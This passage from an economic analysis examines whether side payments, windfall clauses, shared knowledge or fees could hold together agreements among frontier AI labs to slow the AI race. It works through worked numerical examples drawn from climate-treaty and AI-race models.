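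In their model, a country that stays out suffers some harm besides pollution, such as disapproval or exclusion from trade agreements, and this harm grows with the number of signatories. It deters countries from leaving, so the coalition is larger than the three countries in the earlier examples. The signatories then offer each outsider just enough to cover what it loses by cutting its emissions. An outsider makes no profit on its own cuts, but it benefits for free from the cuts signatories buy from other outsiders. A signatory has to help pay for all the outsiders' cuts, so signing becomes less attractive.

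The table gives results from Hoel and Schneider's numerical example, for a case where the best outcome for the world is a 60% cut in emissions. Without controls, each country would emit one unit.

| Countries | Signatories, no payments | Signatories, payments to outsiders | Emissions, no payments | Emissions, payments to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 5.08 | 6.16 |
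| 20 | 14 | 3 | 13.94 | 17.69 |
| 40 | 24 | 3 | 31.12 | 37.65 |

The row for eight countries is the most relevant because there are only a handful of frontier labs. In that row the payments do no harm because every country signs anyway, but they all sign only because the assumed loss from staying out is large enough. A lab would lose much less by staying out if its customers and investors didn't mind. Hoel and Schneider also point out that a formal system of payments to outsiders could make staying out more respectable.

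The founders of a lab agreement can avoid the worst of this by paying labs only for joining. A lab may still delay signing if it expects holdouts to get better terms than early signatories. To discourage this, the founders could announce one payment formula at the start and apply it to every lab, whenever it signs.

### Why differences between the parties help

The results so far depend heavily on the parties being alike. When some parties value the common benefit much more than others do, payments can support larger coalitions without any prior commitment. Ansink and Withagen cite a 2001 paper by the economist Scott Barrett and several later studies for this finding.

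Suppose one country in the fifty-country model values the total effort ten times as much as each of the others does. It can hold together a coalition of six by paying the other five members. (The figures below leave out the benefit from countries outside the coalition, which is the same whether a member stays or leaves.) Before any payment, the keen country gets 787.5 in this coalition and would get 300 by leaving. Each of the other five gets −22.5 and would get 70.5 by leaving. The coalition's total of 675 exceeds the 652.5 that its members could get in total by leaving, so the test is met. The keen country has to pay each of the other five at least 93, or 465 in all, which leaves it with 322.5.

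The keen country doesn't need to promise to stay, although commitment was necessary among identical countries. If it left, the others would make much less effort, and it would lose more than it saved in payments.

Fuentes-Albero and Rubio (2010), in *Can international environmental cooperation be bought?*, compared countries that differ only in the damage they suffer from pollution with countries that differ only in the cost of reducing it. Payments can buy more cooperation as differences in damage grow, but when only costs differ, the scope for cooperation is about the same as among identical countries.

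This is discouraging for an agreement that the labs finance among themselves. In the four-lab example, every lab values the lower risk at 12 and the labs differ only in how the agreement affects their business, which looks more like the case in which payments achieve little. A government is a better candidate for the keen party, because a disaster would harm its whole population, while a lab's owners might count only their own share of the harm.

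### The leader's price when it can free-ride

In the four-lab example, suppose B, C and D would slow down even if A refused. A would then gain 26 by staying out: 22 from extending its lead and 4 from reduced risk. The risk reduction is smaller than before because A, the most capable lab, is still racing. These figures are also hypothetical.

The four labs together gain 23 from the full agreement, but A can get 26 by staying out. The test therefore fails, even if each of the other three would get nothing by leaving. In terms of payments, A would lose 18 by joining and give up the 26, so it needs 44, but the others can pay at most 41.

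| If A refuses | A's outside option | Smallest payment A accepts | Most the others can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps racing | 0 | 18 | 41 |
| B, C and D slow down anyway | 26 | 44 | 41 |

The true shortfall would probably be larger than 3, because B, C and D could free-ride too. For example, if C could get 5 by leaving while the rest slowed down, it would have to keep 5 of its gain, and the others could pay only 36.

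Labs known to be willing to slow down alone have a weaker bargaining position, because the leading lab, which they most want to bring in, will require a larger payment to join. Slowing down alone may still be right, since some restraint is better than none, but these labs should not expect it to persuade the leader to follow.

B, C and D might not go ahead without A. In the example, B and C gained business because they could catch up while A stood still. If A stayed out, they would lose customers to it, and the reduction in risk might be too small to make up for that. In that case A would have no agreement to free-ride on, and its price would return to 18. The free-rider problem is most serious when the agreement would be worth having without A but worth much more with it.

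Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, describe such situations as a game of chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, each party wants the others to hold back, but would rather hold back itself than have nobody do so. Some parties then cooperate while others take advantage of them, and the parties struggle over who gets which role. A leader that can convince its rivals it will never sign may get the better role without being paid.

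### Climate simulations

Real countries differ in many ways, so several economists have put payments into numerical models of climate change and the world economy. Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus proposed using money from both inside and outside a coalition to hold treaties together in *Optimal transfers and participation decisions in international environmental agreements*. Following the test above, the sharing rule in this line of work gives each member what it could have had by leaving, plus a share of anything left over. An earlier version of the paper (Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus, 2005) applied the scheme to a well-known climate model and found that suitable payments might induce almost all countries to sign a treaty that none would want to leave.

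*Incentives and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*, a later simulation study by Bosetti, Carraro and colleagues, reached a less hopeful result. The coalition of all countries was not "potentially stable", meaning that no set of payments could hold it together. Some smaller coalitions were potentially stable, and depending on the assumptions these could keep greenhouse gases to as little as 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent. More ambitious targets caused the coalition to collapse. Only the coalition of all countries would choose to keep concentrations below 550, and then only under particular assumptions.

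In both studies, payments can hold together a larger group than would form without them. The studies also suggest that the last few members are the hardest to keep, because a country gains most from staying out when nearly everyone else is in. A climate treaty can still work without a few small emitters, but a pacing agreement that included every lab except the leader would lack its most important member. The collapse under ambitious targets is also relevant, because a stricter limit on AI development would let a lab outside the agreement pull further ahead. Labs that cannot afford to pay the leader to join a strict agreement might be able to afford the payment for a milder one.

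These simulations assume countries settle the terms once. Weikard and Dellink (2008), in *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations*, found that the same sharing rule is no longer the best when countries can renegotiate. Labs would surely want to renegotiate, perhaps every few months, because each new model could change which lab is ahead and what it would gain by leaving.

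Members may also fail to pay, because each would rather someone else paid the reluctant party. Finus notes that countries have built up a large backlog of unpaid contributions under the few environmental treaties that provide for payments, including the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. B and C would likewise each want the other to pay A.

### Making it worse to stay out

If the money is insufficient, the founders can try to reduce what a lab gets by refusing. One way is a minimum-participation clause, under which the agreement takes effect only if certain parties join and lapses if one of them leaves. Carraro and Siniscalco explain that when a coalition collapses as soon as one member leaves, it is stable whenever its members prefer it to having no agreement. Naming A in such a clause would therefore reduce A's outside option from 26 to zero and the payment A needs to join from 44 to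 18. Some models of the windfall clause, an advance pledge by AI developers to give away a large share of any extremely large profits, rely on a similar condition that everyone must sign.

Labs could write such a clause into a contract, but they might not stick to it. If A refused and the other three still preferred slowing down to racing, they would be tempted to waive the clause, and A would refuse in the hope that they did. The clause is more believable if the other labs' obligations end automatically and nobody can revive them without a new negotiation. Legislatures could do something similar by passing a law that takes effect only when other named countries have passed an equivalent one. Either way, the clause puts safety at risk, because a lab that refused on principle could prevent any slowdown.

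The clause also gives every lab it names a veto, which that lab can use to demand money. Even D, which needs no payment to join, could refuse to sign until it was paid if the clause required its signature. The founders should therefore name only the labs without which the agreement would be nearly worthless.

Penalties on outsiders reduce the gain from staying out. If staying out cost A 5, its outside option would fall to 21 and its price for joining to 39, which the others could just afford. According to Ansink and Withagen, the economist William Nordhaus found in 2015 that large climate coalitions with substantial emission cuts need sanctions, such as higher tariffs on countries that do not join. The labs have few good penalties to use. They could threaten to resume racing if A stayed out, but this would endanger them as much as A and punish every lab that had kept its word. Carraro and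 Siniscalco make the same point about countries that threaten to pollute more.

A government has better options, such as refusing to buy from a lab outside the agreement or restricting its access to advanced chips. It could do less to a foreign lab with its own chip supply and a large home market. The government also has to be willing to accept its own losses from the penalty, and Carraro and Siniscalco warn that some countries would lose from carrying out sanctions even though they gain from the treaty. A government that relied on A for its military or public services might be in that position.

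The founders can also reserve benefits for members. A benefit worth 5 to A would reduce A's price to 39, just as the penalty did, though somebody would have to pay for it. Carraro and Siniscalco suggest linking environmental treaties to cooperation on research, as long as the results don't leak to outsiders. Labs that shared research this way should not withhold safety methods that an outsider needs to prevent a disaster, because that would raise the risk for everyone.

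Using shared research to attract members can limit a coalition's size. Members get a competitive advantage from shared technology only while their rivals lack it, and Carraro and Siniscalco show that this advantage shrinks as more parties join. Beyond a certain size, the existing members may prefer to turn newcomers away. Labs with a successful research pool might therefore exclude a follower whose participation would make everyone safer. A government that helped fund the pool could prevent this by making its money conditional on admitting any lab that accepted the limits.

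## Models of AI races with sharing between rivals

A lab that slows down may fall behind in a race, whereas a country that cuts its emissions in the treaty models bears only the cost of the cuts. Several economists and AI researchers have modelled AI races, though most leave out payments between the rivals. Their models still show which lab would refuse to slow down, and some are simple enough to add a payment and check whether the lab would then agree.

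### A race in which safety costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of an AI race in 2016. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and add a way to share the prize.

Each of *n* labs has a capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a lab's score is its capability minus its safety. The lab with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, and a disaster leaves every lab with nothing.

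A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser. Here *e* is enmity, which measures how bad a lab considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. If *e* is 1, the two are equally bad, and if it is 0, the lab doesn't care who wins. Before anyone knows whether there will be a disaster, the expected payoffs are therefore

winner: *s*

loser: (1 − *e*)*s*

where *s* is the winner's safety in both lines.

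Suppose the labs know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which would give it almost *s* − Δ instead of (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety only until these two amounts are equal, which happens at

*s* = Δ/*e*

If the leader's advantage, Δ, is at least as large as the enmity between the teams, *e*, the leader can be fully safe and still win. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, which means a 40% chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.60 and the runner-up's is 0.30.

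### The windfall clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a company's pledge to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. They intended it to spread the benefits of AI. Signing would cost a company little upfront, because profits on that scale are unlikely. Bova and colleagues asked whether the clause would also make the AI race safer.

Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner donates. Let *d* be donation enmity, which measures how much the labs dislike seeing the money go to the chosen causes. If *d* is 0, a donated dollar is as good as a dollar kept, and if it is 1, donating the whole prize is as bad as a disaster. The expected payoffs become

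winner: (1 − τ*d*)*s*

loser: [(1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *d*)]*s*

The clause narrows the difference between winning and losing. The runner-up then has less reason to cut safety in order to overtake, so the leader can be safer with less risk of losing its lead. If the labs pledge everything, it makes no difference to them who wins, and they all choose full safety.

Suppose there are two labs, μ is 2 and enmity is 0.5, and the labs decide whether to sign before they know which of them is ahead. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is about 23%, averaged over the capabilities they might have. Each lab has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.77 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5), or about 0.58. If they pledge everything, the risk falls to zero and each lab gets 1 − *d*, where *d* is donation enmity. They will therefore sign if *d* is below about 0.42.

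A more dangerous race makes signing more attractive. With four labs instead of two, the same formulas give a 39% risk of disaster, and the labs will pledge everything if donation enmity is below about 0.62, so they would sign even if they liked the chosen causes somewhat less than a rival's victory.

The labs could also sign later, when everyone knows who is ahead. Take the leader whose safety would be 0.6, and let donation enmity be 0.5. The smallest pledge that produces full safety is

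τ = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *ds*) = 0.4/0.7

or about 57%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, because losing part of the prize hurts it less than a 40% chance of losing everything. The runner-up's payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The leader would accept a pledge as high as 80%, at which point it would be back to 0.60. If donation enmity were above 0.625, no pledge would be acceptable to it.

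A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without the clause gains nothing by signing. Its payoff is already 1, and any pledge reduces that unless the leader values donations as highly as its own profits.

This also weakens the case for signing early. Bova and colleagues argue that labs would rarely want to withdraw from an early clause once they learned their positions, because that knowledge often increases the average incentive to sign. But in the two-lab example, the leader is at least 0.5 ahead about 56% of the time. Such a leader would have been safe anyway, and would do better by breaking its pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues also worried about enforcement, because a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

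Bova and colleagues also assume that the clause takes effect only if every lab signs. Like a minimum-participation clause in a treaty, this condition prevents free-riding but gives every lab a veto.

### Paying the losing lab instead

The windfall clause sends money to good causes rather than to the lab that loses the race. The losing lab benefits from the lower risk and perhaps from the good causes, but gets no compensation for its lost market.

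Suppose instead that the winner must pay a share *t* of the prize to the loser. Bova and colleagues do not consider this case, but their payoffs are easy to adapt to it. The winner gets (1 − *te*)*s*, since it dislikes money going to its rival, and the loser gets (1 − *e* + *te*)*s*. In the example with a lead of 0.3, a payment of about 24% of the prize is enough for full safety.

| Agreement | Share of prize given up | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
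|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Donation to good causes | 57% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Payment to the losing lab | 24% | 0.88 | 0.62 |

In this example, the leader is equally averse to donating a dollar and paying it to the runner-up, but the runner-up values a dollar of its own twice as much as a donated one. Paying the runner-up therefore does more to stop it from cutting safety, and both labs are better off than under the windfall clause.

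The comparison assumes that a lab can divide the prize and pass on part of it. This is reasonable for profits, but a company that values control over a powerful technology can't easily give its rival 24% of that control. A promised payment might also attract weak labs into the race hoping to be paid. A leader that is already safe would refuse this agreement for the same reason it would refuse the windfall clause.

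### Paying in knowledge

A leader can also compensate a rival with technology. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, who study technology races between states, found that a leader may share discoveries with a laggard to keep it from racing. The laggard gets some of the benefits it would have raced for, and the leader no longer has to hurry.

The example above helps show when such a bargain is possible. If the runner-up stopped, the leader could be fully safe, and the runner-up would get 0.5. But the runner-up could get almost 0.7 by overtaking a fully safe leader. The shared knowledge must therefore be worth at least 0.2 to the runner-up, and the leader must lose less by sharing it than the 0.4 it gains from the end of the race.

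Knowledge can satisfy both conditions more easily than cash, because the leader still has it after sharing it. For example, the leader might license a drug-discovery model for use in a country where it does no business. The license could be worth a great deal to the recipient and cost the leader almost nothing.

The laggard could use what it learns to catch up. If it kept racing and the shared knowledge reduced the lead from 0.3 to 0.2, the leader would have to cut its safety from 0.6 to 0.4. The leader therefore needs a way to check that the laggard has stopped racing, or it must share only knowledge that is useful outside the race. It also can't take knowledge back if the laggard breaks its promise, so it should share a little at a time. Finished products and access through the leader's own servers are safer to share than training methods, because the leader can withdraw them.

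### Restraint without payment

The payments discussed so far compensate a lab for not racing, but a lab that fears disaster enough may slow down without one. In September 2026 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models two profit-maximizing companies that can change speed at any time. The model includes no payments, so it helps show when companies would slow down without them.

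Each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (its maximum), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no risk while the more capable company is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level there is a hazard, a probability per unit of time that a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. The hazard may rise as the leader gets further ahead of safety research. It continues during a pause because existing AI models are dangerous too.

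If company *i* has capability *A*ᵢ and its rival has *A*ⱼ, its profit is

exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), with α > β > 0

A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

Suppose the companies are level and exactly on the safety line. If both advance only as fast as safety research, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β) without risk. If both race, their profits grow at α − β until a disaster occurs. Racing together adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to profit growth. A company that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits.

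Fudenberg and Koh compare these two rates with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety line its actual value. They consider equilibria in which each company bases its speed only on the current capabilities and the state of safety research.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Both race; they cannot sustain permanent pacing |
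| Between the two thresholds | Both racing and pacing are possible |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is possible; racing regardless of the situation is not |

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is ½, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1. If the unit of time is a year, the lower threshold corresponds to a 39% chance of disaster within a year. The figure is so high partly because the example assumes very fast growth, with profits multiplying by about 2.7 a year when both companies race, and partly because it counts only the companies' own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about harm to society would find it easier to slow down.

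Below the lower threshold, two evenly matched companies would both earn less by pacing than by racing, so no payment between them could make pacing worthwhile for both. A government could pay them enough, because it also counts the harm that a disaster would do to everyone else. Between the thresholds, both companies would prefer pacing, but each has to expect the other to do its part, so they need a credible agreement more than they need money.

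In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile, the follower races while the leader waits for it to catch up. The leader may advance with the safety line, pause if it is above the line, or race a little further before pausing. Once the companies are level and safety research has caught up, they advance together. The leader therefore gives up its entire lead without receiving a payment.

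The leader waits for the follower because it expects the follower to slow down later. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, the leader starts on the safety line with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has 0.10. If the follower were going to race forever, the leader would race at once, because racing would give it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3396 from waiting. If the leader expects the follower to slow down after catching up, it is willing to wait.

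But the leader will not wait if safety research is too far behind, because it would forgo too much growth and still face the danger from existing models during the pause. A payment from the follower might persuade the leader to wait if the follower would gain more from a pause than the leader would lose. The follower would often have to borrow the money, because most of its gain comes after it has caught up.

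Speeding up safety research can also encourage restraint. If the hazard is the same at every level above the safety line, raising *g* from ½ to ¾ halves both thresholds. A government could therefore fund safety research instead of paying the companies directly, and it might get more restraint per dollar, though the model does not include the cost of the research.

Restraint is harder when companies can hide their most capable models. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company deploys a new capability after a fixed delay, and that the capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only then. During the delay, a company can race in secret while its rival keeps to the agreed speed. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed, a six-month delay lets the cheater build a lead of three months' full-speed progress.

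Pacing fails at any delay if the effective hazard is below the lower threshold, and can survive any delay if the hazard reaches the upper threshold. If the hazard is between the two thresholds and never exceeds the upper one however far ahead the companies get, pacing is possible only when the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed would help by revealing progress before deployment. Without them, a side payment would have to cover the extra profit from cheating as well as the cost of slowing down.

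### When a pause preserves the lead

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader lets the follower catch up. If both sides pause instead, the leader keeps its lead and the follower loses the chance to overtake. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues examine this kind of moratorium between two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026.

Each state either races toward superintelligence or pauses to make development as safe as possible. If a state wins by racing, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. Let *K* be the cost of the catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1. When the rival is pausing, each state will also pause if *K* is at least

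frontrunner: *bW*(1 − *P*) − 1

laggard: *bWP* − 1

*P* is the probability that the frontrunner wins if both states do the same thing, and *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, where 1 means the winner takes all. The number *b* measures how much racing against a pausing rival improves a state's chances, relative to the risk it adds.

The laggard's threshold is higher because it would probably lose if both paused. With a winner-takes-all prize and the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues consider, *b* is about 5.2. If the states are evenly matched, each will join a pause when *K* is at least 1.6. If the frontrunner has a 95% chance of winning, it will pause for any positive *K*, even if the laggard races. The laggard will pause only if *K* is at least 3.9. When *K* is positive but below 3.9, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which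 Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

Their model has no transfers, but a payment could solve this problem. Suppose *K* is 2 and the frontrunner's chance of winning is 95%. The laggard gains about 0.05 by racing instead of pausing, but the frontrunner loses about 0.20 as a result. The frontrunner could therefore pay the laggard to pause and still be better off. The payment can be small because the laggard gives up only a small chance of winning.

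Such a bargain may not last, however. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studied how long two countries would keep to a mutual pause if each could secretly resume development. In the model, the gap between their capabilities stays the same during the pause, but their computing power doubles every six months. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a follower that cheats can catch the halted leader. It would need 12 months if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two years.

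The countries pay for monitoring that would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month. If a country discovers cheating in time, it resumes development as well. Let *w* be the number of months it has to respond, and let *c* be the cost to each country of one unit of monitoring. The pause can hold if some level of monitoring satisfies both

*m* ≥ ln[(cheat − race)/(pause − race)]/*w*

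*m* ≤ (pause − race)/*c*

for both countries. The words in the formulas stand for a country's payoff from successful cheating, an open race and a mutual pause. The upper condition makes cheating unattractive. The lower one ensures that monitoring doesn't cost more than the country gains from the agreement.

In Gan's main example, these payoffs are 3.2 for cheating, 1.0 for racing and 2.5 for pausing, and *c* is 27. With these values, the countries need at least 6.9 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months, at which point the pause is no longer in both countries' interest.

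Two changes could extend the pause. If the countries also agree to do the same amount of safety research, and can verify that they do, the pause becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. If the cost of monitoring is halved instead, the pause can last until month 31.8. These dates depend on assumed payoffs, and Gan does not offer them as forecasts for a real treaty.

Gan's model has no transfers either, as each country pays its own monitoring costs. But a payment to the follower could matter when the stakes are unequal. In the main example, each country expects half of the control over AI after an open race. If the leader expects 55% instead, the pause keeps that same split, so the follower gains less from pausing and more from successful cheating. The last date at which the agreement can hold then falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

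Suppose the leader promises to pay the follower 0.18 at the end of the pause if the follower has not cheated. Each then gets a payoff of 2.5 from the pause. Adding the payment to Gan's formulas moves the date back to just after month 18. The follower has more to lose by cheating and is willing to spend more on monitoring. The leader gains less from the pause than before, but still enough to take part. The payment works only if the follower believes the leader will pay and the leader can withhold the money after discovering a breach.

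### Financing safety through deals between labs

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, June 2026) proposes a voluntary arrangement in which an independent matchmaker would help pairs of labs share computing power, data and research results. The matchmaker would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The deals speed up AI development, so the fee is meant to equal the resulting increase in expected harm from a disaster. This follows the economist Arthur Pigou's idea of taxing an activity by the amount of harm it causes.

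The model starts from a situation in which labs would race even though the expected value of deployment is negative once they count the risk. Enough alignment research eventually removes that situation. For this to happen, Kapelko needs several assumptions:

- The labs gain more from a deal than they pay in fees, and would spend more than the fee if they arranged the deal themselves.
- They expect enough future deals that they will not cut out the matchmaker after meeting through it.
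- The flow of deals never falls below some minimum, and the research pays off before the leading lab is ready to deploy.
- The research improves safety without doing too much to advance capabilities.

Kapelko proves that more deals cannot solve the problem if too much of the research advances capabilities. In a stricter version of the model, a very large number of deals is counterproductive even if only a small share of the research advances capabilities.

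The assumption that labs will accept the fee also looks doubtful. Kapelko's working hypothesis is that large labs gain far more from deals than any reasonable fee would cost them. But the gain from a deal is proportional to the labs' value, while the fee is proportional to the cost of a disaster. Suppose safety knowledge accumulates at a rate of 0.5 a year, labs do two years of safety research before deployment, and their value grows by 50% a year. Kapelko's formulas then imply that two labs will pay the fee only if a disaster would cost less than about 1.4 times their combined value. A global disaster could easily cost much more than that, and a fee low enough for the labs to accept would then not cover the harm.

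Kapelko's model assumes that the two labs in a deal split the gain equally. This transfers value between them, though not as compensation for losing. If labs worth $100 billion and $20 billion make a deal that adds 10% to their combined value, each gets $6 billion before fees. The smaller lab grows by 30% and the larger one by 6%. This might persuade a follower to join, but a leader that cares about its relative position may prefer to keep its resources to itself.

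### Paying a leader or paying a follower

The models differ in what they let the parties exchange, and in who gives something up.

| Model | Parties | Transfers | Who gives up what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bova and colleagues | Labs | From the winner to good causes | The winner gives up part of the prize |
| Stafford and Trager | States | Knowledge, from leader to laggard | The leader gives up exclusive knowledge, the laggard stops racing |
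| Fudenberg and Koh | Companies | None | The leader gives up its lead |
| Roussel and colleagues | States | None | The laggard gives up its chance to overtake |
| Gan | Countries | None | Both give up the chance to break out |
| Kapelko | Labs | Equal split of gains from deals; fees go to research | A leader may give up some relative position |

Which side needs a payment depends largely on whether the agreement preserves the lead. If both sides stop where they are, the leader keeps its advantage and the follower is more likely to refuse. If the follower may catch up, as under a common ceiling on capabilities, the leader is more likely to refuse. The leader may still accept without a payment if the risk is high and it expects the follower to slow down afterwards.

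A follower that is far behind should accept a small payment, because it gives up little chance of winning. A close follower gives up more and can demand a larger payment, but it also puts more pressure on the leader to cut safety, so the leader gains more by stopping it. In the Armstrong model, a leader with a lead of 0.3 can raise its expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.88 by paying the runner-up. A leader with a lead of 0.5 or more is already safe and has no reason to pay.

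Paying a leader is harder because a leader that feels safe gains little from an agreement, and its lead may be worth more than the follower can afford. The follower's profits from catching up also come later, if at all. A government or an investor could lend the follower the money, or the follower could offer the leader a share of its future profits. A share would give the leader an interest in the follower's success, which might also make the leader less eager to resume the race.

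Either payment would have to come in instalments that stop if the recipient breaks the agreement. This works only if the payer can detect a breach before the recipient gains a decisive lead. As Gan's example shows, the time available to detect a breach can shrink even while the visible gap between the rivals stays the same, so the instalments may have to become more frequent as a pause goes on.

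## When safety gains are speculative or cannot be transferred

In the four-lab example, the leader, A, accepts a common ceiling on capabilities because the followers, B and C, pay it to do so. This assumes that each lab values the lower risk of disaster at $12 billion, a figure nobody can check, and that B and C will pay A from other funds, since greater safety earns them no money. Compensation can fail if either assumption is wrong.

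### Speculative gains

A lab's valuation of the agreement combines its guesses about how much the agreement lowers the probability of disaster and how much the lab would lose in one. If each lab would lose $120 billion, a valuation of $12 billion means that the agreement lowers the probability by ten percentage points. If the labs decide that the reduction is only five points, each values the agreement at $6 billion, for a total of $24 billion. Their businesses still lose $25 billion in total, so the surplus falls from $23 billion to −$1 billion and no scheme of payments can satisfy all four labs. They break even at $6.25 billion each, a reduction of about 5.2 points.

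Nobody has the data to tell whether an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points or ten. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three racing labs with three that follow a common rule on how much computing power they use for research. In the main case, the chance of catastrophe is 75% under the race and 6% under the rule, so the rule nearly quadruples the labs' chance of surviving to enjoy their profits. But the 75% is a judgment from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the top of a range that goes down to 25%. If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, even a rule that removed all the danger would raise the labs' chance of survival by only a third.

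The labs may not agree that slowing down helps. In Gan's model, delay gives safety researchers more time but also keeps existing dangerous models in use for longer. If the researchers learned nothing in that time, delay would only increase the danger. A lab that doubts the value of more research time could therefore consider the agreement harmful, however much it fears a disaster.

### Disagreement about the risk

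Payments can work even if some labs do not believe in the danger, as long as the four labs' valuations, each based on that lab's own beliefs, add up to at least 25.

| Who doubts the danger | Value of lower risk to A | Value to each of B, C and D | Smallest payment A accepts | Most the others can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 12 | 18 | 41 |
| A, completely | 0 | 12 | 30 | 41 |
| Everyone, by half | 6 | 6 | 24 | 23 |
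| B, C and D, completely | 12 | 0 | 18 | 5 |

The other labs can still afford to compensate a leading lab that sees no danger. If the other labs see no danger themselves, they have almost nothing to offer, even to a worried leader.

Labs can also disagree about who would win the race. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon imagines two parties dividing $100, either of which can start a fight that costs each of them $20. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from a fight, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. But if both are sure they would win, each wants at least $80, and no split of $100 can give that much to both.

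*Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010) gives the general condition for lawsuits. The parties cannot settle if their estimates of the chance that one side wins differ by more than their combined cost of disagreement divided by the amount at stake. Suppose two labs are racing for a market worth 100, and racing costs each of them 20, mostly through the risk of disaster. They can settle if each puts its own chance of winning at 70% or less. If they think racing costs only 10 each, the limit is 60%. So the less danger labs see in racing, the less overconfident they can be about winning and still settle.

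Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so sharing information ought to help labs agree. But he knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis concluded from an opponent's firmness that their own side was less likely to win a war. Labs may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, because the risk is so hard to assess.

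The prospect of better evidence can delay a deal. In bargaining models that Yildiz reviews, each party expects new information to support its position, so it waits for the other to learn this and accept its terms. B and C might expect the next generation of AI models to frighten A into accepting less, while A expects B and C to learn from the same models how valuable its lead is. Yildiz reports that parties in such bargaining models can lose about 17% of what they are dividing by waiting. Labs could lose more because they would be racing in the meantime.

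### Exaggerated losses

A knows better than anyone what its lead is worth, and it will get more money if the others overestimate it. The others have an incentive to play down what A's restraint is worth to them. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that such incentives can prevent worthwhile deals even when both parties are rational. They considered one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object, under these conditions:

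- Each party knows its own valuation and treats the other's as a random draw, independent of its own.
- The two ranges of possible valuations overlap, and any value within each range can occur.
- Both parties care only about their expected gain, and either can refuse to take part.
- Nobody else contributes money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Such a procedure would have to let each party profit from telling the truth, and those profits would add up to more than the average gain from trade.

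Suppose A is selling its restraint, the other three labs act as a single buyer, and each side thinks that any valuation from 0 to $60 billion is equally likely for the other. Scaled to these figures, an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite shows that even the best procedure produces a deal only when the buyers' value exceeds A's loss by at least $15 billion. In one such procedure, both sides name a price at the same time and split the difference if the buyers' price is higher. A, which would lose $18 billion, asks for $27 billion. The others, who could pay $41 billion, offer about $32 billion, and the two sides settle near $30 billion. Because a deal requires a surplus of at least $15 billion, each lab must value the lower risk at $10 billion or more, instead of $6.25 billion.

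Despite the theorem, the parties in this example still capture 84% of the possible gains, because the 44% of worthwhile deals that fail are the ones with the least to gain. A fixed price of 30 that each side can only accept or refuse would capture 75% and give neither side a reason to lie. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) found that the parties lose at most half of the possible gains to private information when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. A published compensation rate may therefore be better than months of haggling over each lab's true loss.

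The conditions also fit the labs imperfectly. The labs' valuations are not independent, because they all depend on the same risk of disaster. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) showed that two parties can sometimes trade efficiently if the value of an extra dollar depends on how rich they are. Having many buyers and sellers also makes efficient trade easier, but there are only a few frontier labs.

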